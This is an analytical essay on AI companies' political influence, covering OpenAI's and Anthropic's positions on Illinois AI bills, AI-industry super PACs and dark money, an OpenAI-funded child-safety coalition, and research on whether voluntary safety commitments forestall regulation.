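In April 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, a liability shield that Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham had introduced on 4 February. The bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing one. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes policy experts who considered it more extreme than anything OpenAI had supported before.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Two law professors interviewed in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the bill's test of intent or recklessness, because liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies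 would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

Limiting liability has a respectable precedent. Since 1957, American law has capped what nuclear plant operators owe after an accident, on the theory that nobody would build plants otherwise. But those operators must carry insurance and contribute to a fund for victims, whereas SB 3444 required developers only to publish documents.

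Anthropic opposed the shield even though the shield would have covered it. This counts in its favour, but only to a degree, because experts expected the bill to fail and so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it. Anthropic also backed an alternative, SB 3261, which would have required public plans on safety and child protection, a system for reporting incidents, and liability when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. So it was willing to accept liability for some harms to children.

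OpenAI changed its account in May, when Lehane said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, as WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reported. That is hard to accept in full, because PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes the shield as the bill's central provision, and a company that supports a bill without its central provision usually says so. Still, one part of a fast-growing lobbying team could have signed off carelessly. The April entry should stay as it was, with the correction under its own date.

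OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Calvin, one of its critics, had predicted that OpenAI would push Illinois to copy California and New York and leave the audits out. He told Politico that the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset". His praise is more credible than a friend's would be, given his history with the company.

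*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors will confirm whether a company complies with its own framework. A company that perfectly followed a modest plan would therefore pass. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, instead complained that the bill was "all liability and no standards" and would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors.

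His association, whose partners include Google, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, sent legislators a letter opposing the bill on the morning of the House vote. The House passed the bill 110 to 0. OpenAI's endorsement probably didn't decide a vote that lopsided, and a cynical company might have endorsed the bill just to join the winning side. But the association's letter shows that OpenAI could still have opposed the audits that week.

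## Following political money and coalitions

OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois, while an association that is partnered with Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, opposed them. A company rarely has to oppose a bill in its own name. Its executives and investors can fund election campaigns, its trade associations can send letters, and nonprofits can run advertisements.

### Where the records are and where they stop

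Election filings are the easiest records to use. A super PAC must tell the Federal Election Commission (FEC) who gave it money, how much and when, and must ask individual donors for their employer. Anyone can search the filings by employer, but the search misses gifts with no employer listed. In the filings that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) compiles, Greg Brockman's $12.5 million gift to the super PAC Leading the Future lists OpenAI as his employer. His wife Anna's $12.5 million gift has only a note that the committee had asked for the information, so a search for OpenAI would find half of the couple's money.

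Company names can also make donations hard to trace. As a government contractor, the AI search company Perplexity cannot legally spend money on federal elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes that a legally separate company, Perplex AI, gave Leading the Future $100,000. In California, OpenAI's money appears under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". It helps to collect a company's legal names from its registration documents before searching for its donations.

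A company's lobbying reports show how much it spends on its own lobbying. OpenAI spent about $3 million in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024, according to Futurism. Trade associations report their lobbying separately, under their own names.

Committees that work on state elections generally file with the state, so federal records can miss them. Meta took this route, announcing $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another called the American Technology Excellence Project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, later listed both as dormant. It found that two smaller committees, Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois, were using Meta's money, and it counted only $1.9 million in spending. A record of Meta's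 position should include both the $65 million announced and the $1.9 million spent, because a state legislator may worry about a large fund even if it never spends anything.

The money trail usually stops at a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after the section of the tax code that covers it. These groups may campaign on issues and don't have to name their donors to the public. If one gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as the donor and the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous, which Americans call "dark money".

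California's rules sometimes make public the top donors behind committees that contribute to ballot campaigns. For one tax measure, the state's official list of contributors, the FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, shows that the money came from a committee whose top donors were the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor John Doerr.

### Leading the Future

Leading the Future supports congressional candidates who favour a single national approach to AI. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, describes the goal as a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker built on FEC filings, describes a network that wants federal rules to override stronger state ones on issues such as consumer protection and liability. Both descriptions amount to preemption, but they differ on how strict the national rules would be.

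Leading the Future copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024, and they campaigned on whatever voters cared about instead of on cryptocurrency. Leading the Future's advertisements may likewise not mention AI. In Texas, the group praised a candidate as a "MAGA warrior". Voters who want to know an advertisement's purpose have to look up the committee that paid for it.

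The lead committee collects the money and funds Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It had bought no advertisements for or against candidates itself by June 2026. In October, a fourth committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates friendly to data centres. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that uses advertisements to ask Congress for a national standard.

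Four people supplied almost all of the money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and Perplex AI and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave smaller sums.

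The Brockmans had also pledged a second $25 million. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that they had backed out, and Leading the Future declined to comment on that to Reuters. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit says they withdrew amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts the couple's political giving at $50 million, but that is their total for all recipients, mostly Republican campaigns, and doesn't mean that the second gift went ahead.

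The employees were angry about the campaign against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Its advertisements attacked his past work at Palantir, which has contracts with the immigration enforcement agency ICE. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and noted that Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors.

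Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future's spending may have hurt him, but Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice as much. There is a better case that the campaign was a warning to other legislators. In February, Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher rules, said members of both parties were scared of a repeat of Fairshake's success. But the campaign also cost Leading the Future the Brockmans' second gift, worth about three times what it had spent against Bores.

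In November, 41 of the 48 candidates whom Leading the Future supported won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17. These win rates are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive race, the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost.

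Some of the winners may not vote as the donors hoped. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". In Florida the group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. But a group needs fewer allies to stop legislation than to pass it, and Hunt pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

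### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different figures for Leading the Future because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than $140 million | What the network announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised |
| $80.8 million | Contributions that its super PACs reported to the FEC, apparently with $5 million counted twice |
| $75.85 million | The gifts of the donors named above, added together |
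| At least $54 million | Bloomberg's figure for spending on the midterms |
| $37.3 million | Independent expenditures in federal races |

An independent expenditure is money that an outside group spends to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It is the best figure for comparing groups because all of them have to report it, but it leaves out running costs and state races such as Donalds's. Think Big had spent $23.1 million in total by mid-October, but its independent expenditures had reached only $18.8 million by December. Costs like these probably explain much of the gap between $37.3 million and Bloomberg's $54 million.

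The double counting comes from transfers. Think Big's first $5.5 million included $5 million from Leading the Future, according to NOTUS, and Citation Needed seems to have counted that sum for both committees. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the lead committee sent $10 million to each of its two main arms in the second quarter. Anyone who adds that $20 million to what the arms spent on advertisements counts it twice.

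The $140 million is harder to check. When the network announced it, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reported that the lead committee had raised $25 million in the first quarter and had about $51 million in hand. Leading the Future (2026) reported the same $25 million to the FEC. Bloomberg later described the $140 million as "committed", so part of it was probably pledges such as the Brockmans' second gift. The rest may have gone to Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors.

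### Public First

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson says Leading the Future prompted its creation. Public First's parent, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that opposes federal preemption and sends money to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic has given Public First Action at least $40 million.

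Leading the Future discloses more about its donors than Public First Action does. Its super PACs name the people who pay for their advertisements. In spring 2026, Transformer found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name. That money must have come from someone other than Anthropic, which had earmarked its first $20 million so that it could not be used to influence federal elections. Six people gave openly to the super PACs, including Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that hiding the other donors "seems pretty standard". That is true in Washington, but Public First lists transparency as its top policy issue for AI companies.

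Anthropic's earmark also restricts less than it seems to. If the company's money pays for a nonprofit's staff, polling and other advocacy, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while a reporter put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. The closest comparable figures are from July, when Citation Needed's *Networks* put independent expenditures at $24.7 million for Leading the Future and $20.8 million for Public First. At that point Public First's super PACs had reported only $9.2 million in contributions. Super PACs report their advertising much sooner than their donors, which may explain part of the gap, but most of the difference probably came through the nonprofit.

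Public First supported winning candidates including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Celeste Maloy, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. It also spent money to help elect Bores to Congress. Anthropic was funding the group even though its policy chief, Jack Clark, had publicly criticised Bores's bill. This is consistent with preferring a flawed rule to no rule, though critics suggest that Anthropic wants policies that would help its business.

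### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

Anthropic gave in its own name, so its gift belongs on the company's record. The Brockmans' gift is harder to attribute, because OpenAI calls it personal and said the company itself was staying out of the midterms. Critics such as Charlie Blaettler respond that the leaders who now speak in favor of regulation set up a super PAC to defeat the candidates who support it. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

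Attributing every employee's donation to the employer would be unfair. Anthropic's staff had given Bores $168,500 by February 2026, but most of them have no say in what the company tells legislators. Attributing investors' donations to the companies they back would also be unfair, since Andreessen Horowitz backs many companies and doesn't speak for OpenAI.

How much of a super PAC's money counts as corporate depends on how its donors are classified. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $50.1 million of Leading the Future's money to corporations. That matches the combined gifts from Andreessen, Horowitz and Perplexity AI, so the report appears to treat the two investors' money as corporate and the Brockmans' as private. This is defensible because Andreessen and Horowitz run the firm that bears their names, but a critic of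 OpenAI can't cite the total as if it included the Brockmans' gifts.

A personal gift can reasonably count as evidence of a company's position if the donor helps decide or announce that position and the recipient campaigns on laws that affect the company. It should be listed separately, with the donor's name and the date, and should count for much less if the company publicly disagrees with what the recipient is doing.

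Under this rule, the Brockmans' gift counts. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president and signed the White House safety pact on its behalf. Six months before he gave the money, OpenAI had asked the federal government for the kind of preemption that Leading the Future wants. Even if the gift was personal, OpenAI may still agree with the group. The rule also limits what a critic can claim. The gift is evidence of what OpenAI's leadership wanted in September 2025, but it counts less against the company in late 2026, after Brockman had withdrawn the second gift and OpenAI had begun calling for mandatory rules.

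### The child-safety coalition

A company can also work through a group that appears to belong to someone else. The best-documented example in AI began with a bill on chatbots and children, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

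Common Sense Media then proposed a California ballot measure with similar rules. In December OpenAI responded with a rival measure that mostly repeated existing law. Under both proposals, the measure with more "yes" votes would win (CalMatters, 2026), so the weaker measure could have cancelled the stronger one even if a majority had voted for both.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) called the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent audits, stop advertising aimed at children and prevent chatbots from simulating romance with them. In return, Common Sense Media gave up its proposal to keep minors off chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

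Other advocates objected to the measure's effect on liability. In a letter described in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, two California groups argued that it covered only "severe harms" and left out emotional distress caused by chatbots. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, added that changing the measure after voters approved it would require a two-thirds vote of the legislature. This objection is serious because the technology changes every few months. Common Sense Media answered only that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it would limit families' ability to sue.

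By then the campaign was turning from the ballot to the legislature, and a group called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition was asking child-safety organisations to endorse a list of principles. On 1 April The San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was paying for all of it and that several of those organisations hadn't known. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), which summarises the Standard's findings, reports that three OpenAI lawyers had set up the committee the day before the merger was announced. Emails in February named Common Sense Media as the sponsor and mentioned OpenAI only in the fine print of an attached flyer. By March the flyer no longer mentioned OpenAI either. Two of the 14 listed members resigned, and a third learned of the connection from the Standard's reporter.

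Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quoted a nonprofit leader who called the emails "pretty misleading" but wouldn't go as far as calling it lying. California's official list of contributors supports the central fact, showing $10 million from OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and no other large donor, to a committee for a chatbot safety measure.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo. The French account *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* reports that coalition members and an OpenAI executive had given the Standard a statement, which The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* quotes: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation." That may be sincere, but it addresses the policy, not the emails the organisations were complaining about.

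OpenAI did later support a law, SB 1119, which requires age checks, independent audits and limits on advertising to young people. O'Leary (2026) endorsed it on 31 August in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* and described it as building on the ballot measure. The endorsement also shows that OpenAI wanted to protect ChatGPT's memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to the next. O'Leary welcomed the legislators' efforts to preserve it, and in its letter to the governor OpenAI called such features "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers. Such features also make the product more useful, and therefore harder to leave.

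### Signs of a front group

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate influence, looked at the coalition's website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", which means making a company's campaign look like a popular movement. Several features of the coalition support his view, although some are also common in honest groups. For example, many new organisations start with a single funder, and a company's lawyers may simply do the paperwork.

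Concealment is much stronger evidence. The coalition did not name its only funder on its website or in the text of its emails, where a group proud of its backing would have mentioned it. An outsider can test for this by calling the listed members to ask who funds the group, and by calling anyone the group claims to be working with. Legislators' offices named as collaborators in the coalition's emails told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the group.

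Leading the Future is not a front group by this test. Bores himself said it had been "so transparent" about who it was and why it opposed him. Public First Action hides some of its donors, but Anthropic announced its own gift, so a candidate who accepts the group's help can learn of Anthropic's interest.

Benefit to a particular company from a group's proposals is a popular but misleading sign of who controls the group, because almost any rule on AI helps some company. Critics of the coalition noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also chairs World, which sells age-verification technology, and that the proposals would create demand for it. This shows a conflict of interest, but it is poor evidence of who controls the coalition, because many parents who have never heard of World also want age checks.

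OpenAI has made the same inference about its own critics. In 2025 it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of several small nonprofits to which it sent subpoenas. They had criticized its plan to become a for-profit business, and it suspected rivals of funding them. Ann O'Leary, then a lawyer for the company, said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff "just, like, actually care about this". Encode's campaigning may well have suited OpenAI's competitors, but that would be true whether or not they had paid for it.

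## Whether voluntary safety measures forestall law

A safety programme can hold off a law more quietly than pressure on legislators from lobbyists, donors and friendly coalitions, by making the law seem less worth fighting for. Herbert Phillips, technical director of an American appliance makers' association, once advised his industry that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". In 1995, six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on selling derivatives, in the hope of avoiding legal limits.

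Both examples come from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a paper published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2000. It explains why forestalling law works and when the public should object.

### The price of a campaign

In Maxwell and colleagues' theory of pollution regulation, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees the result and decides whether to press for a law. Pressing for one takes a lot of effort, because people have to learn how the pollution affects them, find each other, agree on a strategy and then lobby against companies that are already organised. If they go ahead, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard.

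Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public but cost 45 in campaigning to obtain, leaving a net gain of 55. If companies offer a voluntary programme worth 56, the public does slightly better by accepting it than by campaigning. The companies do much better, because they avoid the law by providing little more than half of its benefit.

| What the companies do | Does the public campaign? | What the public ends up with |
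|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 100 − 45 = 55 |
| Deliver a programme worth 40 | Yes | 100 − 45 = 55 |
| Deliver a programme worth 56 | No | 56 |
| Promise 56 and deliver 20 | No, if it believes the promise | 20 |

The third row shows why voluntary measures can be defensible. Even if a company acts only to avoid a law, the public can end up no worse off than under the law, after accounting for what it takes to pass the law.

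The public does better in the full theory than in this example, because the theory assumes that the programme stays in place even if the public campaigns, so the campaign starts from a better position. The public might then reach 104 at a cost of 43, which leaves it with 61, and the companies would have to offer at least that much to prevent a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues prove that successful forestalling leaves both sides better off than a law imposed on companies that had done nothing. The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's lobbying works, and they say there is no general reason to expect that effect to be either positive or negative.

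Maxwell and colleagues compare voluntary programmes with the law the public would otherwise have won. They also show that this law would be too weak, because millions of consumers find it harder to organise than a few companies do. A voluntary programme can therefore be better than that law and still be much worse than a good law.

The cost of campaigning matters as much as the value of the law. Suppose the law is worth 100 to campaigners. If a campaign costs 80, a voluntary programme worth just over 20 to them is enough to prevent it. If it costs more than 100, nobody campaigns and the companies need not do anything. If it costs 5, the companies would have to offer just over 95 and may prefer to fight the campaign.

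A super PAC that makes legislators afraid to sponsor AI bills raises the cost of winning a law. If that cost rose from 45 to 70, a safety programme worth 31 would be enough to forestall the law, where one worth 56 was needed before. When a company's president funds such a group, as Greg Brockman did, an investigator should therefore assess the safety programme and the donations together.

### What happens when the programme is not delivered

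The theory assumes that companies can't reverse their voluntary measures. For example, they might build cleaner equipment into a plant or sell an environmental group the right to dictate how they log a forest. Maxwell and colleagues say in a footnote that a reversible measure would have no strategic effect, because a public that knew the companies could drop it would campaign as before.

Real people often believe promises, which leads to the last row of the table. The public expects 56 and doesn't campaign, but gets only 20, which is 35 less than it would have had by campaigning. Finding out later recovers only part of the loss. Suppose the law would have been worth 20 a year for five years. If the public discovers the failure after two years, a law is worth only 60 more, and subtracting 45 for the campaign leaves 15. After three years the law is worth 40, less than the 45 needed for the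 campaign, so campaigning is no longer worthwhile. A broken promise can therefore protect a company even after everybody knows it was broken.

Five years is a short time for most laws to last, but a long time for a rule about AI models, which go out of date in months. In a later theoretical paper, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), Egorov and Harstad also find that the possibility of self-regulation leads to delays, though it saves administrative costs. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), Dana and Nadler note that the benefits of private governance depend on the initiative being genuine and may be smaller than those of government regulation.

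So the investigator's main job is to check whether the company delivers. This means finding out what the company does now that it did not do before, who outside the company can confirm it, and what would happen if the company quietly stopped. The company's motive matters much less here than it does to the charge of deception, because in the third row a cynical company serves the public as well as a sincere one.

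### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on American factories. From 1987 a federal law made companies report their releases of hundreds of toxic chemicals. Releases of 17 of the worst fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, though no regulation required the cuts. Factories released less per dollar of goods shipped in states with more members of two large conservation groups per resident. One more member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average, after accounting for income, population and the possibility that pollution affects membership.

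In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals on the agency's list.

These results support the claim that the threat of a law makes companies clean up, but they don't show that cleaning up stopped any law, which is the claim that matters to a charge of safetywashing. The results also depend on a binding rule, because nobody could have measured the cuts if the government hadn't forced companies to report. Maxwell and colleagues think the published figures made campaigning cheaper and so pushed companies to do more.

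Some voluntary programmes result from the absence of a law and do not cause it. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) suggests this explanation for programmes in which a government gives companies publicity and modest help for meeting a goal. Officials may use these weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The paper points to American climate agreements that arose without a strong threat of regulation. The same explanation may apply where there is a weak AI pledge and no AI statute.

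### How voters, activists and officials respond

The best direct evidence on how voluntary measures affect demand for regulation comes from experiments. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how companies' voluntary environmental programmes changed support for government regulation among voters, political activists and government officials. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists. Dana and Nadler describe the experiments as covering six environmental issues.

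Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

The result for activists and officials is more striking because activists know the subject and officials help write the rules. It would be less surprising if voters who rarely think about pollution were easily reassured.

People may be even easier to satisfy than the economic theory assumes. In the theory, the public gives up on a law partly to avoid having to campaign for it. Survey respondents can support a law without campaigning, so a fall in their support must have another cause. Perhaps they thought the problem had shrunk, or that the companies deserved a chance to fix it themselves. Surveys also record people's first reaction to a programme, before anybody can know whether the companies will deliver.

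There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to AI. The experiments measured what people wanted, but a legislature can regulate without public support or decline to regulate despite it. They also concerned familiar environmental problems, where people can imagine what a company's promise would achieve. Few voters could say what a good evaluation of an AI model looks like, which might make them more suspicious of a pledge or more willing to leave the matter to the companies.

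### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is the classic test of whether voluntary safety measures deliver what they promise. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

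The programme had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to set up but not what they had to achieve. A company that had to work on the "ongoing reduction of wastes" could satisfy the code by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year and the chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. A member of the association's board described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist, and the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

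King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the same federal reports of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. This kept a plant from looking badly run just because it was large or unavoidably dirty.

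Members were dirtier than other companies of the same size in the same business. They were also larger and better known, which makes sense because a famous company has more to lose from its industry's bad reputation.

After 1990, companies outside the programme raised their annual rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members raised theirs by about 2. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to the companies that stayed out.

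King and Lenox are cautious about the members' slower improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with its own record instead of with other companies. Members might also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly, and toxic releases don't measure worker safety or accidents, which the codes also covered. It is safer to conclude only that the study found no sign that Responsible Care made its members cleaner in those years.

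King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the nuclear industry, where a self-regulating body did improve safety. That body had fewer members and the backing of a federal regulator that could shut a plant down. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties, and that informed outsiders should impose them.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that things had since changed, citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. On the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* page, King himself later reported that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He also wrote that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public concern about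 the danger of making chemicals.

The share prices come close to evidence of forestalling. Investors may have expected fewer laws once the public worried less, though they may equally have expected fewer lawsuits or less trouble with neighbours. Maxwell and colleagues also cite a report that Union Carbide, the company behind the Bhopal plant, had used Responsible Care as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices. This shows a company using its programme to resist a demand, but the demand was not a law. Members showed no extra progress in the programme's first years, when a new promise is most useful against a new bill.

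### A science that is always young

AI companies can also argue, as chemical companies could not, that nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. Yew and Judge describe how this argument reinforces itself. Many AI companies have made "if-then" commitments, promising to add safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. These promises are only as good as the tests, so the companies describe the tests as rigorous. But they also describe the science behind the tests as young and in need of more research. They help pay for that research, which makes the tests look more respectable and, in turn, the voluntary promises look sufficient. Meanwhile, the companies can still cite the young science as a reason to put off binding rules.

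Yew and Judge provide quotations for each step. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI and Amodei told governments that the science was immature. By 2025, OpenAI's safety framework described evaluations with "high precision and high recall", which means few false alarms and few misses, and Anthropic's described "strong evidence" of what a model can do. If the science improved in those two years, the reason for waiting has weakened by the same amount, and the companies should say so.

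The UK AI Security Institute tests companies' models but, for reasons of security and intellectual property, often does not publish the results or whether the company acted on them. Those reasons may be good, but the public learns that a government has tested a model and not what it found. Yew and Judge compare the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose bonds they rated.

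The companies reply that a hasty law can write a poor test into statute. This is a serious objection, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark study offers a good example. A legislator in 2024 might reasonably have required developers to score well on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Because scores on it rise with general capability, the law would have rewarded companies for training bigger models. Safety staff would also have worked on raising a score that was improving anyway, and repealing the law might have taken years.

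That reply works only against laws that prescribe a method. A company can report a serious incident, protect a whistleblower or compensate a victim even if no one agrees on how to measure a model's abilities. A legislature can also require testing and let an agency choose and update the tests. Amodei's phrase was "too prescriptively, too early", an objection to detail and timing that leaves room for a less detailed rule, so a lobbyist who quotes it against an incident-reporting bill is stretching its meaning.

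If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, that is a reason not to write a particular test into law, but it is also a reason not to rely on a company's promise to act on the results of its own test.

Yew and Judge do not show that legislators accepted the argument. Their closest example is open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. Google asked the EU to leave it out of the AI Act, and the final Act exempts free and open-source systems except in certain uses, such as high-risk ones. But many others also wanted that exemption, and open-source software is not a safety programme.

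### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, to protect their models from theft and to report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments were written to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force.

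*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check on whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if not.

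| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average on protecting models from theft | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protection from theft. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six best scores, all at least 60%.

A company can score low without breaking a promise, because the scores count only published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything, and a company has sensible reasons not to describe how it secures its most valuable files. Some companies scored zero on a promise that was odd to ask of them, since they mostly don't build their own models. Apple had been a signatory for only five months when the search ended. Still, after more than a year, outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised the president.

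High scores have a weakness too, because some indicators, like the one on safety research, reward work that a company might have done anyway. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much it discloses more than what the promise changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success, suit each company's business, and require a public report, for instance after six months, showing what the company did differently.

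In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed the voluntary commitments, Biden issued an executive order that required developers to share safety test results. If the commitments were meant to prevent such a requirement, they failed. Congress passed no general AI law, but it rarely passes technology laws of any kind, so this is weak evidence that the commitments forestalled one. Trump later repealed the order but left the commitments alone.

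### The White House accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the government was relying on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework under which developers could submit new models for federal review up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only participating companies would see the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not govern such an important technology. But the government also had other means of pressure, and in June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market until the company improved their security.

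Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a White House lunch for nearly two dozen technology leaders. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control. The last column of the table, which is not part of the accord, lists what an outsider would need in order to check delivery.

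| Layer | What the company should have | What would show that it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls on what models can do and how they behave, including hacking, biological and chemical risks | Reports of incidents and of what triggered a control |
| 2 | An internal team that checks the controls and gets faults fixed | The number of faults found, and how long repairs took |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The auditor's name, who pays it, and its findings |
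| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports | Its members, and whether it can stop a release |

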